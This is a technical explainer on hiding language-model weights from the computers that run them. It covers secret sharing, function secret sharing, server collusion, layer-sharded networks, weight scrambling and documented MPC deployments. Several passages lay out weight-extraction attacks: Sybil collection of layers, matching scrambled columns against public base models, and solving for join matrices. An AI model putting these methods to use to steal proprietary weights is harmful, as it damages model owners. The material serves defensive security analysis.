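The host could instead prove that it ran the right computation. Mouchet and colleagues consider such proofs much harder for the host's work than for the key holders' short steps. The owner could also repeat some of the host's work to check it, since this requires only ciphertexts and public keys. But encrypted runs are so slow that checking even 1% of the answers would take the owner hundreds of times as much computing as answering all the questions itself without encryption.

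## How do several servers run a model that none of them holds?

Homomorphic encryption leaves all the work to one host, which has to compute on ciphertexts much larger than the weights. Secret sharing divides the work among two or more servers. The shares are whole numbers, so the servers can use ordinary arithmetic, but they have to exchange messages throughout the computation. Every server has a share of every layer, whereas some other systems give each computer a few complete layers, which it can read.

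### Multiplying numbers that neither server knows

In additive sharing, the shares add up to the hidden number. Suppose the modulus is 101 and the weight is 6. The owner draws 50 at random for server 1 and gives 57 to server 2, because 50 + 57 = 107, which wraps around to 6. Either share alone is compatible with every weight from 0 to 100. The user splits an input of 7 the same way, into 20 and 88.

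The servers can add the two numbers without exchanging messages. Server 1 adds its shares, 50 and 20, and gets 70. Server 2 adds 57 and 88 and gets 145, which wraps around to 44. The sum of 70 and 44 wraps around to 13, which is 6 + 7. Multiplication is harder because (50 + 57) × (20 + 88) includes products such as 50 × 88, whose factors are on different servers.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The servers receive shares of all three before the computation starts, and neither server knows the numbers themselves. In this example, *a* = 10, *b* = 4 and *c* = 40.

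Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the input *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of the weight *w*. The servers then exchange these differences and add them up, which cryptographers call opening. Both servers learn that *x* − *a* is −3 and *w* − *b* is 2. This reveals nothing about the input or the weight, because *a* and *b* are random and secret. The servers then use a formula that *EncFormer* also relies on:

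xw = c + (x − a)·b + (w − b)·a + (x − a)(w − b)

Both servers know the two differences, so each can compute the first three terms from its own shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. Only server 1 adds the last term.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 50 | 57 | 6 |
| Input *x* | 20 | 88 | 7 |
| *a* | 33 | 78 | 10 |
| *b* | 61 | 44 | 4 |
| *c* | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| *x* − *a* | −13 | 10 | −3 |
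| *w* − *b* | −11 | 13 | 2 |
| Result | 94 | 49 | 42 |

Server 1 computes 15 − 3 × 61 + 2 × 33 − 3 × 2 = −108, which wraps around to 94. Server 2 computes 25 − 3 × 44 + 2 × 78 = 49. The two results add up to 143, which wraps around to 42, or 6 × 7. Each server still has only a share of the answer, and it can use that share in the next layer.

### The servers open the weights only once

The same method works for whole matrices. Suppose *X* is the input, with one row for each token, and *W* is a weight matrix. The triple now consists of random matrices *A* and *B*, with the same shapes as *X* and *W*, and their product *C*:

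XW = C + (X − A)·B + A·(W − B) + (X − A)(W − B)

The servers must not use the same mask *A* for two different inputs. As Ma, Li and Schmid point out in *FuseFSS* (2026), anyone who sees both masked values could otherwise subtract one from the other and learn the difference between the secrets.

The weights, however, are the same in every run. The servers can open *W* − *B* once, when they load the model, and reuse the result, because opening the same matrix again would reveal nothing new. Each run then needs only a fresh *A* and a matching *C*, and the servers open only *X* − *A*. If the owner updates the weights, it has to choose a new *B*, or the servers could work out what changed.

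This greatly reduces the traffic. The 224 large matrices in Llama 3 8B contain about 7 billion weights. With 64-bit shares, each server sends 56 GB to open them, which takes about 45 seconds over a 10-gigabit link. After that, it sends about 6.8 MB per token for all the products with weight matrices, which takes about 5 milliseconds. This later traffic depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers, not on the number of weights.

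The amount of arithmetic still grows with the model. Each server has to multiply by both the opened *W* − *B* and its own share of *B*, each of which is as large as *W*. It also has to use exact whole-number arithmetic, but GPUs are fastest with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### Why softmax and activation functions need so many messages

The servers can add and multiply shares, but they can't easily compare the numbers behind them. In the example, numbers in the upper half of the range stand for negative numbers, as 98 does for −3. A server with a share of 50 can't determine which half the full number is in. To find out, the servers have to check whether their shares wrap around when added, which older protocols do bit by bit over several rounds of messages.

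Running a language model constantly requires such comparisons. GELU, a common activation function, is almost zero when its input is well below zero and almost equal to the input when the input is well above zero. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu et al., 2023) approximates GELU with four pieces: zero below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. The servers compare the hidden number with the three boundaries between pieces, compute the pieces, and select the right one without learning which it is.

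Softmax takes even more steps. The servers must find the largest attention score, subtract it from the others, compute exponentials and divide by their total. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that takes 14 rounds of messages to find the largest of 128 scores. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar scale, needs one over a square root, another function that the servers can't compute directly with addition and multiplication.

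Llama 2 7B computes 45 million activations and 131,072 softmaxes to read 128 tokens. In CrypTen, an earlier system that Gupta and colleagues use for comparison, activations, softmax and normalisation account for about 82% of the traffic when running BERT-base, a small language model.

Ordinary multiplication also needs extra messages, because each product carries the scaling factor twice, as in CKKS, and the servers have to divide one copy out together. In CrypTen, each server shortens its own share without exchanging messages. Gupta and colleagues cite recent work showing that this shortcut does not meet the standard definition of security, and use a method that uses more resources.

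### Function secret sharing and the dealer

Function secret sharing reduces the traffic by splitting a function instead of a number. A trusted party, the dealer, gives each of the two servers a key. When both servers apply their keys to the same number, their results add up to the function's value at that number, but neither key alone reveals the function.

The function, such as GELU, is usually public, but the dealer builds a secret random mask into the keys. Suppose the servers need to test whether the 42 from the earlier example is in the lower half of the range. The dealer has chosen a mask of 70 and given each server a share of it. The servers add these shares to their shares of 42 and open the sum, 112, which wraps around to 11. The dealer's keys encode a test of whether a number minus 70 is in the lower half. Each server applies its key to 11. Server 1 gets, say, 30, and server 2 gets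 72. These add up to 102, which wraps around to 1, meaning yes.

The dealer can't provide a table with an answer for every possible number, because the table would be impossibly long for the roughly 50-bit numbers in a real model. The keys for a comparison are short because their size grows with the number of bits rather than the number of possible values. For GELU, Gupta and colleagues take the larger of the input and zero, then subtract a small correction from a table with only 256 entries. This cuts the GELU traffic for BERT-base from CrypTen's 3.45 GB to 0.16 GB.

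Function secret sharing also changes which steps produce most of the traffic. In SIGMA, activations, softmax and normalisation account for 54% of the traffic for BERT-base but only about a third for Llama 2 7B. Much of the burden has shifted to the dealer, which must supply new keys for each run because the servers can use each key only once. For LLaMA-7B with a 64-token input, Ma and colleagues report 134 GB of keys and other prepared material.

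About 46 GB of this appears not to depend on the number of tokens. That is fairly close to the size of one 64-bit mask for each weight, so servers that kept their masks between runs might need this data only once. The rest is about 1.4 GB per token, which takes more than a second to send over a 10-gigabit link. The dealer can send the material in advance, but a busy service would soon use up whatever it had stored.

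### Who would have to collude?

Adding a dealer creates another way to steal the weights. The dealer knows the mask *B*, and each server knows *W* − *B*, so the dealer and either server can add the two to recover *W*. They can recover the user's input in the same way.

The owner could act as the dealer, because it already knows the weights. This would also let it control how the model is used, since honest servers can't answer a question without fresh material. But it makes little economic sense with present methods, because an owner with enough processors to be the dealer could run the model itself. Ma and colleagues needed 5.1 seconds to generate the material for 64 tokens, while an unencrypted run on one GPU should take around a hundredth of a second.

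Two servers can also produce triples and keys without a dealer by running another protocol together. They would then have to collude with each other to get the weights, but the preparation takes more computation and more messages.

With three servers, a different form of sharing removes the need for triples. The owner splits each weight into three pieces and gives each server two of them, so each server lacks a different piece. The product of two shared numbers has nine terms, and for each term, at least one server has both factors. The servers compute the terms locally, then each sends one number so that every server holds two of the three pieces of the product. They never reconstruct the weights, and for a matrix product each server sends only as many numbers as the result has entries.

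This arrangement requires an honest majority, in which more than half of the servers refuse to collude, because any two of the three have all the pieces between them. Protocols for a dishonest majority protect the weights as long as at least one server stays honest, but they usually need more computation and messages.

| Arrangement | Who could combine to obtain the weights |
|---|---|
| Two servers and an independent dealer | Both servers, or the dealer and either server |
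| Two servers, with the owner as dealer | Both servers |
| Two servers that prepare their own triples | Both servers |
| Three servers with an honest majority | Any two servers |
| Several servers, secure with one honest | All the servers |

A thief can steal the weights by corrupting two parties in every arrangement except the last, where this works only if there are just two servers. Adding a third server in the honest-majority design simplifies the computation but does not increase the number of parties a thief must corrupt. It also gives the thief three pairs to choose from instead of one.

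### What a cheating server can do without colluding with the others

PUMA, SIGMA and FuseFSS assume semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol. To see why this matters, suppose that in the earlier example server 1 sends −12 instead of −13 when the servers open *x* − *a*. Both servers then use −2 instead of −3, and the result is 48 instead of 42, a difference of 6, which is the weight.

In general, adding an error to the opened input adds the same error, multiplied by the weight, to the result. A server working with the user could run the same question with and without the error and compare the answers. In most layers, the rest of the network would scramble the difference. But the last layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix to get the scores for the next token, so changing one number in that input adds a multiple of one row of the matrix to the scores. A user who sees the scores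 for Llama 3 8B could recover the whole output matrix this way with about 4,100 questions, but the other layers would stay secret. Returning only the chosen token would make the attack much harder.

Protocols with malicious security are designed to detect such changes. A common method gives every shared number a tag. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, which the servers also hold only as shares. A server that alters an opened number can't adjust the tag to match without knowing the key, so the others notice and stop. The tags roughly double the data each server has to store.

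Malicious security may not slow the model much once the servers have received their prepared material. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) claim that in this online phase their maliciously secure system, Mosformer, runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as several leading semi-honest systems, or faster, though both models are tiny by current standards. Malicious security does not stop servers from pooling their shares, since they can do this while following the protocol.

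### Systems that have run language models

PUMA is the clearest demonstration of hidden weights on a model of several billion parameters. In it, Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three Alibaba Cloud servers in 2023, using the three-piece sharing described above. The model's owner can supply the weights as shares, and a user can supply the question the same way, without either of them running a server. To look up a token in the embedding table, which also stays secret, the servers compare the hidden token with every entry in the vocabulary and select the right row without learning which it is.

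The abstract gives around five minutes per token. In the detailed results, the system took 200 seconds to produce the first token from an eight-token prompt and 164 seconds to produce the second. The servers had no GPUs, so these times are a poor guide to how fast the method could run now. Dong and colleagues report that the output tokens exactly matched those of the ordinary model.

The newer systems are much faster, but their tests did not hide the weights from both servers.

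| System | Who can read the weights | Hardware and network | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | No single server | Three servers with 128 processor threads each, 0.1 ms round trip | LLaMA-7B, 8-token prompt, one new token | 200 s |
| SIGMA | The model provider, one of the two parties | Two machines with one A6000 GPU each, 9.4 gigabits per second, 0.05 ms round trip | Llama 2 7B, 128 tokens | 23 s |
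| SIGMA | The model provider | As above | Llama 2 13B, 128 tokens | 38 s |
| FuseFSS | Both servers | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU per server; slower networks estimated only | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 8.9 s |
| FuseFSS | Both servers | As above | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 tokens | 10.6 s |

The times for SIGMA and FuseFSS exclude the preparation. FuseFSS also gains less over SIGMA on these models than on BERT and GPT models, where Ma and colleagues claim it is 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast. On the same hardware, SIGMA took 10.9 seconds for the 64-token LLaMA-7B test, so FuseFSS was 1.22 times as fast.

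In SIGMA, *EncFormer* and the protocol by Yang and colleagues, "two-party" means that one party is the user and the other knows the weights. In Yang and colleagues' protocol, the user sends the input minus a random mask, and the server multiplies this masked input by the weights directly. A server with only a share of the weights couldn't do that.

A system described as "two-server" doesn't necessarily hide the weights either. Ma and colleagues split the user's input between two servers but treat the model as public unless they state otherwise. With public weights, each server can multiply its share of the input by the weights without sending any messages. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that uses this to predict whether a secret drug will interact with a public protein. The system performs only linear operations with public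 weights on the drug. It averaged less than 10 milliseconds per prediction in a competition, but the method works only if the servers can read the weights.

SIGMA could probably be adapted to hide the weights from both servers without becoming much slower. Its two parties already compute on masked weights, and the model provider can read the weights only because it supplied them and knows the mask. An owner could give the masked weights to two outside servers and keep the mask from both. Ma and colleagues say their technique for activation functions works with either public or shared weights. Neither paper reports a test of a large model with the weights hidden from both servers.

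### How much storage do the shares need?

Each share of a weight must be as wide as the modulus, however small the weight is, and the modulus must be large enough to hold sums of thousands of scaled products. Gupta and colleagues use 48-bit shares for the Llama 2 models, and Dong and colleagues use 64-bit shares.

For example, a trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 TB, but as 64-bit shares they take up 8 TB on each server. The owner would need 100 H100s at each site just to store the shares in GPU memory, compared with 25 for the ordinary model.

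This is the minimum for two servers. To reuse the opened weights, each server needs both *W* − *B* and its own share of *B*, which together take 16 TB. A server could generate its share of *B* from a short random seed whenever needed instead of storing it, but this takes more computation. In PUMA, each of the three servers stores two pieces of every weight, which also takes 16 TB per server, or 48 TB in total.

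These amounts are large but manageable for a company that trains such models. They are far smaller than the 1,100 TB that homomorphic encryption would need for the same weights at a high modulus, but close to the 13.5 TB it would need at a low one.

### Moving the servers apart slows the model

The servers in these tests were close together. Putting them in different cities, or with different companies, would make it harder for one intruder or government to reach both, but would also make every round of messages take longer. The servers can't start the next step until the messages arrive, and a language model needs thousands of steps for each token.

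Suppose a model has 80 layers and each layer needs 50 rounds, which makes 4,000 rounds per token. The table shows the waiting time, excluding computation.

| Delay per round | Waiting time per token | Waiting time for a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ms | 0.2 s | 1 minute |
| 1 ms | 4 s | 20 minutes |
| 20 ms | 80 s | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The assumed 50 rounds may be too few. Ma and colleagues estimate FuseFSS's running time on slower networks by adding each round's delay to the time for computation and data transfer. Their figures for BERT-base imply about 1,115 rounds in 12 layers, or 93 per layer. At that rate, network delays for the 80-layer model would total 7.4 seconds per token at 1 ms per round and about two and a half minutes at 20 ms.

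In the same estimates, even a small model takes much longer on a slower network. BERT-base takes 1.15 seconds in the direct test. The estimate rises to 3.4 seconds with a delay of 0.5 ms and a bandwidth of 1 GB per second, and to 9.9 seconds with 4 ms and 400 MB per second.

Faster processors would not shorten the wait. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal can travel at most 4,000 km one way in 20 ms. Researchers could reduce the number of rounds, and the servers can handle many users' questions in the same rounds, so the total number of answers need not fall as sharply. But each user still has to wait for every round, because the model produces one token at a time. A chat service would therefore have to keep its servers within a few kilometres of each other, or perhaps in the same building, where they might share guards, power and a landlord.

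## Does splitting or scrambling a model across untrusted computers hide it?

Decentralised inference networks need far fewer messages than secret sharing because each computer, or node, has a few complete layers of the model. A node runs its layers and passes the activations (the intermediate numbers) to a node that has the next layers. No node needs the whole model, but that alone may not stop a node from copying it.

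### Networks that give each node a few layers

*Petals* (2022) describes an early system that lets people pool their computers to run large models over the internet. According to *Integrating LLMs with ITS* (2025), Petals servers typically host transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, and the user's program builds a chain of servers that covers the whole model. The program picks the chain that can run the required layers fastest, according to *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025).

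Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) report in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that systems of this kind reach 6 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model. PUMA took minutes per token on a model a tenth of that size, but it ran without GPUs.

Newer networks divide models in much the same way. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the company Nesa in which users submit questions through an app linked to a blockchain wallet. A message broker assigns the work to nodes according to their resources and reputation scores, and each node runs one piece of the model. Pluralis Research, where Long and colleagues work, used layer sharding to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet in a public run called Node0.

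Each node can read its own layers, so this division is not secret sharing. If 20 nodes divide an 80-layer model equally, each holds the finished weights of four layers, whereas a secret share would look like noise. Petals was built to make large models accessible, and Long and colleagues point out that it has no mechanism to prevent anyone from extracting the model.

An incomplete copy can also be valuable. An attacker with most of the layers could keep them fixed and train replacements for the rest. If the attacker's nodes held the layers on both sides of a missing one, the attacker would also see that layer's inputs and outputs, which are ideal training data for a replacement.

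### How quickly can one operator collect the layers?

One operator can run many nodes under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose the operator controls a fraction *f* of the nodes, and the network assigns the layers to nodes at random *t* times. A given layer misses the operator's nodes every time with probability (1 − *f*)ᵗ. On average, the operator therefore sees this share of the layers:

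1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

| Share of nodes | 10 assignments | 60 assignments | 300 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

After 60 assignments, an operator with 5% of the nodes would still lack three or four layers of an 80-layer model on average, and would have only a 2% chance of having them all. After 93 assignments, that chance would be about 50%.

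These figures assume that the network has one copy of each layer. Real networks keep several, to serve more users and keep running when a node drops out. With *R* copies, Long and colleagues derive the same formula with *Rt* in place of *t*. Ten copies would therefore cut the 60 assignments to six. With daily reassignment, the operator would have 95% of the model in under a week instead of two months.

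An operator sees much less of the model if each node keeps its layers permanently, because *t* stays at 1. An operator with 5% of the nodes then sees 5% of a model with one copy of each layer, or 40% with ten copies. The network could also restrict each participant to a single group of layers. But the operator can get around both rules by leaving and rejoining under new names, so they work only if new names are hard to get.

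Requiring a deposit for each node makes it more expensive to run many nodes under different names, but perhaps not expensive enough. In a network of 1,000 nodes with a $10,000 deposit per node, running 5% of the nodes would require $500,000, which the operator would get back on leaving. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. The network could threaten to confiscate the deposit, but it would have to prove that the operator had copied the layers on its nodes, and a node that copies its own memory sends no unusual messages.

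Identity checks are more effective because they limit how many nodes one operator can run, but they also restrict an open network to approved companies. The most defensible form of layer sharding would use a few vetted operators, each permanently assigned one group of layers. The model would run at nearly its normal speed, and a thief would have to corrupt several companies to get all of it. But each company could still read its part of the model, and the owner would have to trust them not to pool their parts.

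### Equivariant encryption

A network can also scramble the weights before it distributes them. Buban and colleagues call their method equivariant encryption. An operation is equivariant if scrambling its input simply scrambles its output in a corresponding way. They require that

decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

where *p* is the unscrambled data and *F* is any operation the method supports.

The simplest example of scrambling is reordering a network's hidden units. Suppose the input is 2 and three hidden units multiply it by 3, −1 and 5, which gives 6, −2 and 10. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 6, 0 and 10. The next layer multiplies these by 1, 4 and 2 and adds the results to get 26. If the owner moves the last unit to the front, the first set of weights becomes 5, 3 and −1, and the next becomes 2, 1 and 4. The hidden values are now 10, 6 and 0, and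 the output is still 20 + 6 + 0 = 26.

The host computes the right answer without knowing the original order, and the computation takes no longer. But reordering the hidden units alone doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, because the reordered network works as well as the original. The owner also has to scramble something at the network's input and output. In the attacks that Buban and colleagues analyse, this is the numbering of the tokens. The user's software replaces each token's number with a secret one before sending the question, and reverses the replacement in the answer.

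They mainly claim that this hides questions, answers and activations from the nodes that run the model, and they mention hiding the parameters only in passing. The obvious weakness for an owner is that users need the secret numbering, so a host could sign up as a user and then run its copy of the model as it liked.

The experiments measure speed and accuracy. With scrambling, Llama 3.1 8B took 9% longer when it handled one request at a time and about the same time as usual in batches of 256. Its confidence scores matched the ordinary model's almost exactly. For two of the three smaller BERT-type models, the match was only 88% and 92%, which is surprising for a method supposed to be exact.

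The security argument rests on the number of possible scramblings. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has far too many orderings for anyone to try them all. But a newspaper cryptogram has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and people still solve it by hand because some letters are more common than others. Buban and colleagues describe attacks that gradually improve a guess by using word frequencies, or by using another language model to check whether a decoded answer makes sense. They don't report trying these attacks, and they don't test whether anyone can recover the weights.

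Equivariant encryption adds almost no delay, so it could still be useful against a node operator who casually looks through users' questions. An owner whose weights are worth billions would need much stronger evidence that it is secure.

### Why a public base model helps the attacker

Researchers have tested scrambled weights more thoroughly in a related setting, where a company puts its model on a customer's device that has a TEE on its CPU but not on its GPU. The TEE sends scrambled weights to the GPU, which does the large multiplications. The TEE then corrects the results and does the lighter steps itself. Unlike in equivariant encryption, the user never gets the key.

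This can save a lot of time. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a 1.49-fold slowdown for its scheme, compared with 112-fold for running the whole model in the TEE. But this approach saves time only if correcting a result takes much less work than computing it, so most schemes use simple changes, such as reordering the columns of a weight matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows why these changes are too simple. A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Reordering the columns rearranges the arrows and scaling changes their length, but neither changes their direction.

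Companies often make a specialised model by fine-tuning a public one, which barely changes the directions of the weight columns. In one comparison, the cosine distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006 on average, while the next closest public column was 0.80 away. An attacker can therefore download the public model and use it to tell which column is which. The remaining errors are mostly in the columns' lengths, which the attacker can correct with a little more training.

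Wang and colleagues tried this on BERT, GPT-2 and an image model with five scrambling schemes, and matched over 98% of the columns correctly. The stolen models scored 1.67 times as well as models copied only through questions and answers, close to the 1.70 times achieved without scrambling.

### A better mask, and how it failed

The same researchers proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column. This changes the columns' directions, and the TEE needs only one extra product, for the secret vector, to undo it. They argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as learning with errors, the problem that CKKS relies on for its security.

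Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak a year later in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Every column contains some of the same secret arrow, so an attacker can find the arrow by analysing all the columns together. After removing it, the attacker can make use of the public model again. The attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns in six tests. Three recovered classification models gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. The attack required no queries to the model and took under 12 seconds for BERT.

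The argument from learning with errors was also wrong. To show that breaking ArrowCloak is at least as hard as solving learning with errors, its designers needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote the problem of breaking ArrowCloak to look like learning with errors, which doesn't show how hard it is.

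A natural fix is to use more secret arrows. Liu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Secret arrows | Recovered model agrees with the original | TEE's extra arithmetic, as a share of doing the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

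With 512 arrows, the stolen model does no better than random guessing, but the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the same problem in general terms. If *X* is the input and *W* the weights, the owner could hide *W* completely by adding a random matrix *R* of the same size. The GPU would then return *XW* + *XR*, and the TEE would have to subtract *XR*, which takes as much work to compute as *XW*. Secret sharing avoids this problem because a second server can do the extra multiplication. A scheme with only one powerful computer has to use a structured mask, and an attacker can look for that structure.

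Zhou and colleagues found that ArrowCloak, LoRO and another recent scheme, TSQP, share a weakness, and built one attack that works on all three. They also propose a stronger scheme, but they tested it only against that attack and don't claim it is secure in general. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports another weakness, this one in designs that save time by reusing a fixed set of precomputed secrets. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe existing schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure, and propose another design.

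The attacks by Wang, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues all assume that the victim fine-tuned a public model. Scrambling might work better than these results suggest for a company that keeps its whole model secret, because the attacker would have no public model to work from. But this is a weak reason to rely on scrambling, because designers have repeatedly declared schemes secure after testing them against only a few attacks. The schemes make more sense for cheaper models on phones and laptops, where the alternative may be no protection.

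### Layers that stop fitting together

Unextractable Protocol Models, from Long and colleagues, combine scrambling with layer sharding. They are meant for groups that train a model together and want to sell access to it, which they can't do if any participant can leave with a copy. The network divides the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and keeps changing the weights so that stages captured at different times don't fit together. This resembles share refresh, although each node can still read its own stage.

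For example, a toy model could have one stage that multiplies its input by 6 and a second that multiplies by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. At each change, the nodes choose a random number, multiply the first weight by it, divide the second weight by it, and then delete the number.

| Time | Random number | First weight | Second weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
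| 2 | 5 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 240 | 0.125 | 30 |

An attacker who captures the first weight at time 1 and the second at time 3 gets 12 × 0.125 = 1.5 instead of 30. To join them, the attacker needs the factor of 20, the product of the last two random numbers, 4 and 5. A node sees the random number for a change it takes part in, so this attacker knows the 4 but not the 5. Weights captured only one change apart would be easy to join, so the network makes new nodes wait for two changes before they start.

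A real model uses a random matrix *T* in place of the random number. One stage multiplies its last weight matrix by *T*, and the next multiplies its first weight matrix by the inverse of *T*, which cancels *T*. For Llama 3.2 1B, *T* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, far too many numbers to guess. Long and colleagues mostly use random rotations for *T*, which cause little rounding error because they don't stretch or shrink the data.

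A transformer also adds each stage's input to its output, which ties the changes at both ends of a stage together. To get a set that fits, the attacker therefore has to capture every stage within three consecutive time steps. With *S* stages and *R* copies of each, the chance of this in any given three steps is

[1 − (1 − f)³ᴿ]ˢ

A network can undo the protection by keeping too many copies of each stage. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the nodes, the model has 20 stages, and the network reassigns the nodes and changes the weights every 30 seconds. With three copies of each stage, the attacker has about a 0.2% chance of success in a year. With ten copies, it could expect to succeed in about an hour. The real danger should be much lower, because Long and colleagues expect attackers to control no more than 1% of the nodes and advise letting nodes keep their stages.

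### What the tests found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The models predicted text as well as before with 32-bit weights, but with 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable, unless each node kept a high-precision copy on disk and applied the changes to that copy. With a change every 30 seconds, answers took about 3% longer, network traffic rose by 0.1% and GPU memory use rose by 10%. These figures come from simulations on one machine, so they leave out the delays of a real network.

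The researchers also considered an attacker who has captured every stage, but at different times. When joined, the stages of Llama 3.2 1B predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. The attacker could repair the joins by training the model further. Lowering its perplexity to 20, about the level of Meta's original, took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch, and lowering it to 17 took about 80%.

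The captured weights still save the attacker something, though less as the target gets harder. If the same percentages held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the attacker would save $20 million to $40 million but still have to spend $60 million to $80 million. Most thieves couldn't afford that, but a state or a large competitor could. It is uncertain whether the percentages hold for models hundreds of times larger.

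An attacker might also need less training if they kept the captured weights fixed and trained only the joins between layers, instead of retraining everything. The unknown part of each join is a single matrix of about 4 million numbers. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and so 15 joins, which makes about 63 million unknown numbers, or 5% of the model.

The attacker may not need to train. If the same input passes through the network during both captures, the activations at the join differ only by the missing matrix. With enough such inputs, the attacker can solve for that matrix directly, using very little computation. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because a network handling a large stream of data is very unlikely to send the same input to the attacker's nodes twice. They would also check activations for signs of tampering.

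That answer is convincing for training but less so for a public chat service, where the attacker can also be a user. It could send the same questions during its time hosting each stage and wait for some to reach its nodes. These would be ordinary questions with genuine activations, so a check for tampering would find nothing. The network could look for repeated questions, but many honest users ask the same things.

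Even without these attacks, the changing weights protect only against someone who collects the stages over time. All the stages have to fit together at any given moment for the model to work, so if the operators of one complete set of stages saved their weights at the same moment and pooled them, they would have the whole model without any retraining.

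## Where have servers been trusted not to collude, and how was that arranged?

Secret sharing protects data only if the servers don't pool their shares. Since 2008, several organisations have run real systems that depend on this to protect farmers' bids, tax records, browser statistics and iris scans, but not model weights. PUMA split a language model's weights into secret shares, but all three of its servers were in Alibaba's cloud, so the experiment did not test whether separate operators would collude.

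### Sugar-beet contracts in Denmark

Danisco was the only company processing sugar beet in Denmark, and several thousand farmers had contracts to supply it. When the EU cut its support for the crop, the farmers needed a national market to trade these contracts. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the resulting January 2008 auction in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* and believe it was the first large-scale practical use of multiparty computation.

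It was hard to find an acceptable auctioneer. A bid listed how much a farmer would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, which revealed much about the farm's productivity and finances. Danisco could have used this information when it renegotiated its contracts. ERCIM News explains that the growers' association, DKS, couldn't run the auction alone because some of the contracts served as security for farmers' debts to Danisco. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive.

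Danisco, DKS and the research project that built the system, SIMAP, each ran one server. Any two of them could have reconstructed the bids together. DKS had little reason to help Danisco against its own members, so Danisco would probably have needed the researchers' help to learn the bids. The researchers had no obvious use for the bids and presumably wanted the demonstration to succeed.

None of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of planning an attack, but Bogetoft and colleagues write that none of them wanted responsibility for storing the bids. If nobody could read the bids, the organisations didn't have to negotiate over who should have access or who would be responsible for a leak. They chose a semi-honest protocol and ran it on three Dell laptops on one local network. A representative of each organisation started the computation with a password and a private key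 on a USB stick. 1,229 farmers took part, and about 25,000 tonnes of production rights changed hands.

Bogetoft and colleagues argue that secure hardware would not have solved the same problem. A single protected machine would still have had access to all the bids, and the parties would have had to agree on who installed, updated and backed it up. They suggest that each party should instead use secure hardware to protect its own server.

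### Tax and education records in Estonia

In 2015, Estonian statisticians wanted to know whether students who work during their degrees are less likely to graduate on time. This required linking over 600,000 education records with more than ten million tax records, which tax secrecy rules made difficult. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how they linked the records using Sharemind, a multiparty computation system from the Estonian company Cybernetica.

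Cybernetica ran one of the three servers. The Information System Authority and the Finance Ministry's IT centre, both state bodies, ran the other two. All three operators would have had to collude to recover the data from the stored shares. During the computation, collusion between two would probably have been enough, as is usual with three-server protocols.

The hosts signed a contract with the Ministry of Education in which they promised to compute only the agreed functions, not to collude, and to delete the data on an agreed date. The statisticians discovered late that they had mixed up the codes for students' status, which made some graphs unusable. They could not repeat the work because the hosts had already taken the servers offline, as agreed.

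The hosts also had a legal reason not to reconstruct the data. After reviewing the design, Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate concluded that the study did not process personal data and needed no permit. Pooling the shares would have brought back the legal risks of processing personal data, and Bogdanov and colleagues report that avoiding those risks was important to the hosts.

The Finance Ministry's IT centre already processed the tax records, so it could have gained only the education records by colluding. It could also stop the study at any time by switching off its server, and the other hosts couldn't restart the computation without its agreement. This gave the tax authority's side a veto in practice, but didn't protect against the other two hosts colluding.

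Before agreeing to take part, the IT centre reviewed Sharemind's source code. It found the software well engineered but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on the protocols' peer review. At first, the centre compiled the programs for itself and the Information System Authority, while Cybernetica compiled its own. The parties later decided that Cybernetica would supply the compiled programs to everyone. From then on, malicious code in Cybernetica's build could have reached all three servers even if the parties had kept their promise not to collude.

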